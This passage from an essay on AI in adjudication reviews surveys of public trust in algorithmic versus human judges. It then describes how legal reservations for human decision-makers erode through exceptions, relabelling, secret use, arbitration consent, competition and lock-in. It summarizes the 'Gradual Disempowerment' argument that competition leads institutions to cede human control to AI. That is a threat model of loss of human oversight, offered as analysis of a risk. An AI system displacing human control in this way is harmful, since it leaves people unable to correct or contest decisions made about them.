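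Chen and colleagues also estimated the causes of the gap in the 2021 experiment. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of it, beliefs about thoroughness for 27%, and John's opportunity to put his case for only 2%. These estimates assume that no unmeasured factor influenced both people's beliefs and their fairness ratings, which nobody can verify. Participants trusted the algorithm less even though the stories had told them that both it and the judge were highly accurate. Good test results may therefore persuade people only slowly.

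Adding a human reviewer closes the fairness gap much faster. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 7,651 participants. Some participants read about a person who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept final authority. This closed the gap even when the person barely scrutinized the recommendation. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) found that people rated decisions made by a person and an AI together much like decisions made by a person alone.

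That result should worry supporters of the final-say rule. If a minimal review satisfies people as much as a thorough one, an institution can cut the review to almost nothing without losing public approval. Chen and colleagues call this danger "human-washing".

Simon Friis and James Riley tried to separate objections to AI's performance from objections of principle. They surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations in 2025, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Each participant rated a sample of the occupations twice, once for AI as it was and once for an imagined AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people. The public supported automating 30% of occupations with the existing AI and 58% with the imagined one.

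The other 42% of occupations lacked that support even with superior AI, but moral revulsion explains only part of this. People considered 12% of occupations off-limits on principle, according to the study's abstract, reproduced in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026). On a 1-to-7 scale of moral repugnance, automating the clergy scored 5.91 and automating file clerks 2.17. The category of administrative law judges, adjudicators and hearing officers scored 5.62, just below marriage and family therapists and just above athletes.

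That category covers people who do much the same work as Nevada's unemployment referees, so the public seems to object in principle to automating a job that governments are already partly automating. At least for hearings, this is also evidence against Cary Coglianese's prediction that people will come to demand machine decisions. But the participants were imagining superior AI, and presumably few had waited a year for a hearing. They might answer differently after seeing such a system succeed or fail.

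Between April and July 2026, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI (*What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, 2026). Each person considered nine personal tasks, one from each of nine areas of life such as travel, money and mental health, and said how much of each task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it.

| How much the AI should do | Share of the 2,601 answers |
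|---|---|
| None | 16.0% |
| A little | 17.7% |
| A moderate amount | 25.6% |
| A lot | 25.8% |
| All of it | 15.0% |

People were most reluctant to delegate mental health and emotional support to AI, choosing "none" in 31.8% of answers on that topic, compared with 10.4% for travel. Trust in the AI most strongly predicted how much people wanted to delegate. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with wanting about half a point more delegation. People who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted to delegate slightly less, even after the researchers controlled for trust.

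Wheeler and colleagues emphasize that people want to delegate work while keeping control. Some participants did ask for this, for example by wanting an AI to find an appointment but not confirm it without permission. However, only 8.8% of the survey's written answers explicitly asked for a right to approve or override what the AI did. The survey included no legal or civic tasks, and most participants already liked AI. The survey is therefore better evidence of what people will delegate when they bear the consequences than of what they will accept from a court.

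### How a reservation can disappear without repeal

A legislature that tried to abolish human judges would face a public fight. It could much more easily keep the rule requiring human judges and reduce the number of decisions the rule affects.

*Exceptions* openly reduce the share of decisions reserved for people. Suppose a law reserves civil judgments for judges but lets software decide claims below €7,000, and four claims in five are that small. The reservation is still in force, but judges decide only a fifth of the cases. News reports in 2019 described an Estonian plan to use AI for claims up to that amount, though Estonia's justice ministry said in 2022 that it was not developing an AI judge. An exception for small claims is reasonable if people would otherwise wait years or give up. The danger is that each successful exception makes raising the limit look like a minor change.

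An agency can *relabel* a program's decision as advice by calling the program's refusal a "recommendation" and having an official sign the letter. The EU Court of Justice made this harder when it held that a credit score can itself be a decision, but the ruling helps only where the law covers the score and somebody brings a case.

With *tolerated secret use*, even the label stays the same. In April 2025 John LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to set aside his arbitration loss to the video game company Valve, alleging that the arbitrator had used AI to write the award. People who suspect secret use can rarely prove it, and decision-makers have a reason to stay quiet about it. *AI and the Erosion of Law's Moral Authority* reports experiments in which people gave a judicial opinion less moral authority the more AI had contributed to it. If secret use becomes common enough, the people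 in charge may decide, as officials in correspondence chess did, that allowing it for everyone is fairer.

*Consent* takes disputes out of court altogether. Lat, in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, suggests that courts try AI judges in minor cases if every party agrees and can appeal to a human. Lat was about to contest a traffic ticket he had received months earlier and would gladly have taken an immediate ruling from a "judge-bot". That seems reasonable, since he would have known what he was agreeing to, had little to lose, and been able to appeal.

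Consent to private arbitration may be much weaker. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued entirely in writing. Both sides must agree to use it, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft award before it becomes final. Builders and contractors with lawyers can probably judge whether that suits them, but a shopper who clicks "accept" on a retailer's terms can't. American courts generally enforce arbitration clauses in such terms and set aside awards only on narrow grounds, such as fraud or a biased arbitrator, so a clear legal error usually stands.

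If retailers put AI arbitration into their terms, AI could replace human decision-makers in millions of disputes without any change to the rules about judges. Legislatures can prevent this. French law, for example, requires the arbitrator in a domestic case to be a natural person.

### Competition as the driving force

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues explain why institutions might give up human control even if almost nobody wants that outcome. In outline, they argue:

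1. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation.
2. Organizations that replace people with cheaper and more capable AI gain an advantage over those that don't.
3. Competition therefore pushes organizations to hand over more work and more decisions, even if each would prefer a slower pace.
4. As institutions come to need people less, people lose the means of making institutions respond to them.

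Competition can weaken a reservation even if nobody attacks the rule. Suppose one arbitration service uses people, takes three months and charges $5,000, while another uses AI, takes three days and charges $200. Companies will write the cheaper one into their contracts, and the human service will shrink or adopt AI too. A government that keeps human hearings may similarly face yearly comparisons between its backlog and that of a neighboring state that uses AI.

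The argument is strongest where one side chooses how disputes are settled and the other side suffers from the mistakes, as when a retailer sets the terms for its customers. It is weaker for criminal trials, because a defendant can't take his case to a faster court, and for elections, because no rival can offer voters a cheaper way to choose the same parliament. But ministers still compete for money, and a justice ministry that spends heavily on juries has less for everything else.

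Competition can also protect a reservation. Chess tournaments compete for spectators and sponsors, and a tournament that let players consult programs would probably lose both. The same could be true of a school that advertises human teachers or an arbitration service that advertises human arbitrators, if customers can tell whether the claim is true and are free to choose. Competition is less likely to protect reservations for claimants and defendants, because they mostly can't choose who decides their cases.

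### Early choices that are hard to undo

Kulveit and colleagues fear that institutions will keep changing until people have lost control. By contrast, Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, warns that courts which adopt AI may keep the law from changing enough. American common law develops as judges apply old rules to new facts and occasionally revise those rules. Crootof argues that rules become harder to revise once they are turned into software, because officials have paid for the system and organized their work around it, companies lobby to keep it, and people stop noticing that anyone chose its rules.

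An experiment that Crootof cites shows how much such early choices can matter. Researchers asked groups of programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits in New York. For the same set of driving data, programs written to follow the letter of the law issued an average of 498 tickets, while those written to follow its intent issued an average of 1.5. Either version could have gone into service as "the speed limit", and drivers would have had little idea that another was possible.

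A human judge with the final say might not correct a program whose results no longer fit social values. Crootof points out that such systems usually leave people to handle exceptional cases, whereas a change in values makes the program's results seem wrong in ordinary ones. A judge who has relied on the program for ten years may also have lost the skill or inclination to question it. Crootof accepts that locking in a rule in advance has benefits, as constitutions show, but worries that a company will often be the one choosing the rule.

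Part of this warning is out of date. Crootof had in mind programs that keep applying patterns from old data until someone retrains them. A court can now give a language model a statute passed yesterday and have it apply the new rule today. But these models can also change when nobody meant to change the law. At an event that Lat describes, the former federal judge Katherine Forrest called this "model drift". A developer's update might make a system slightly harsher toward tenants, and a court that hadn't tested the new version might not notice for months.

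Crootof's concern about dependence on the system has held up better, and it fits the argument about competition. Competition may push a state to adopt a system, and the loss of staff then makes the change hard to reverse. Suppose a state installs an AI system for benefit appeals in 2027 and lets 200 of its 250 hearing officers go over the next five years. If voters in 2032 want people to hear appeals again, the state will have to recruit and train 200 officers while appeals keep arriving. The 50 who remain will mostly have learned the job by approving the system's drafts.

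A reservation can also become locked in. A constitutional clause that banned machine advice in every benefit decision might do little harm while the advice is poor but lead to thousands of avoidable errors a year once it is good, and still be very hard to amend. Crootof cites a proposal by the law professor Eugene Volokh to replace AI judges every three years so that they keep up with changing values. Legislators could give reservations justified by human accuracy a similar expiry date and renew them only after testing people with and without the current software.
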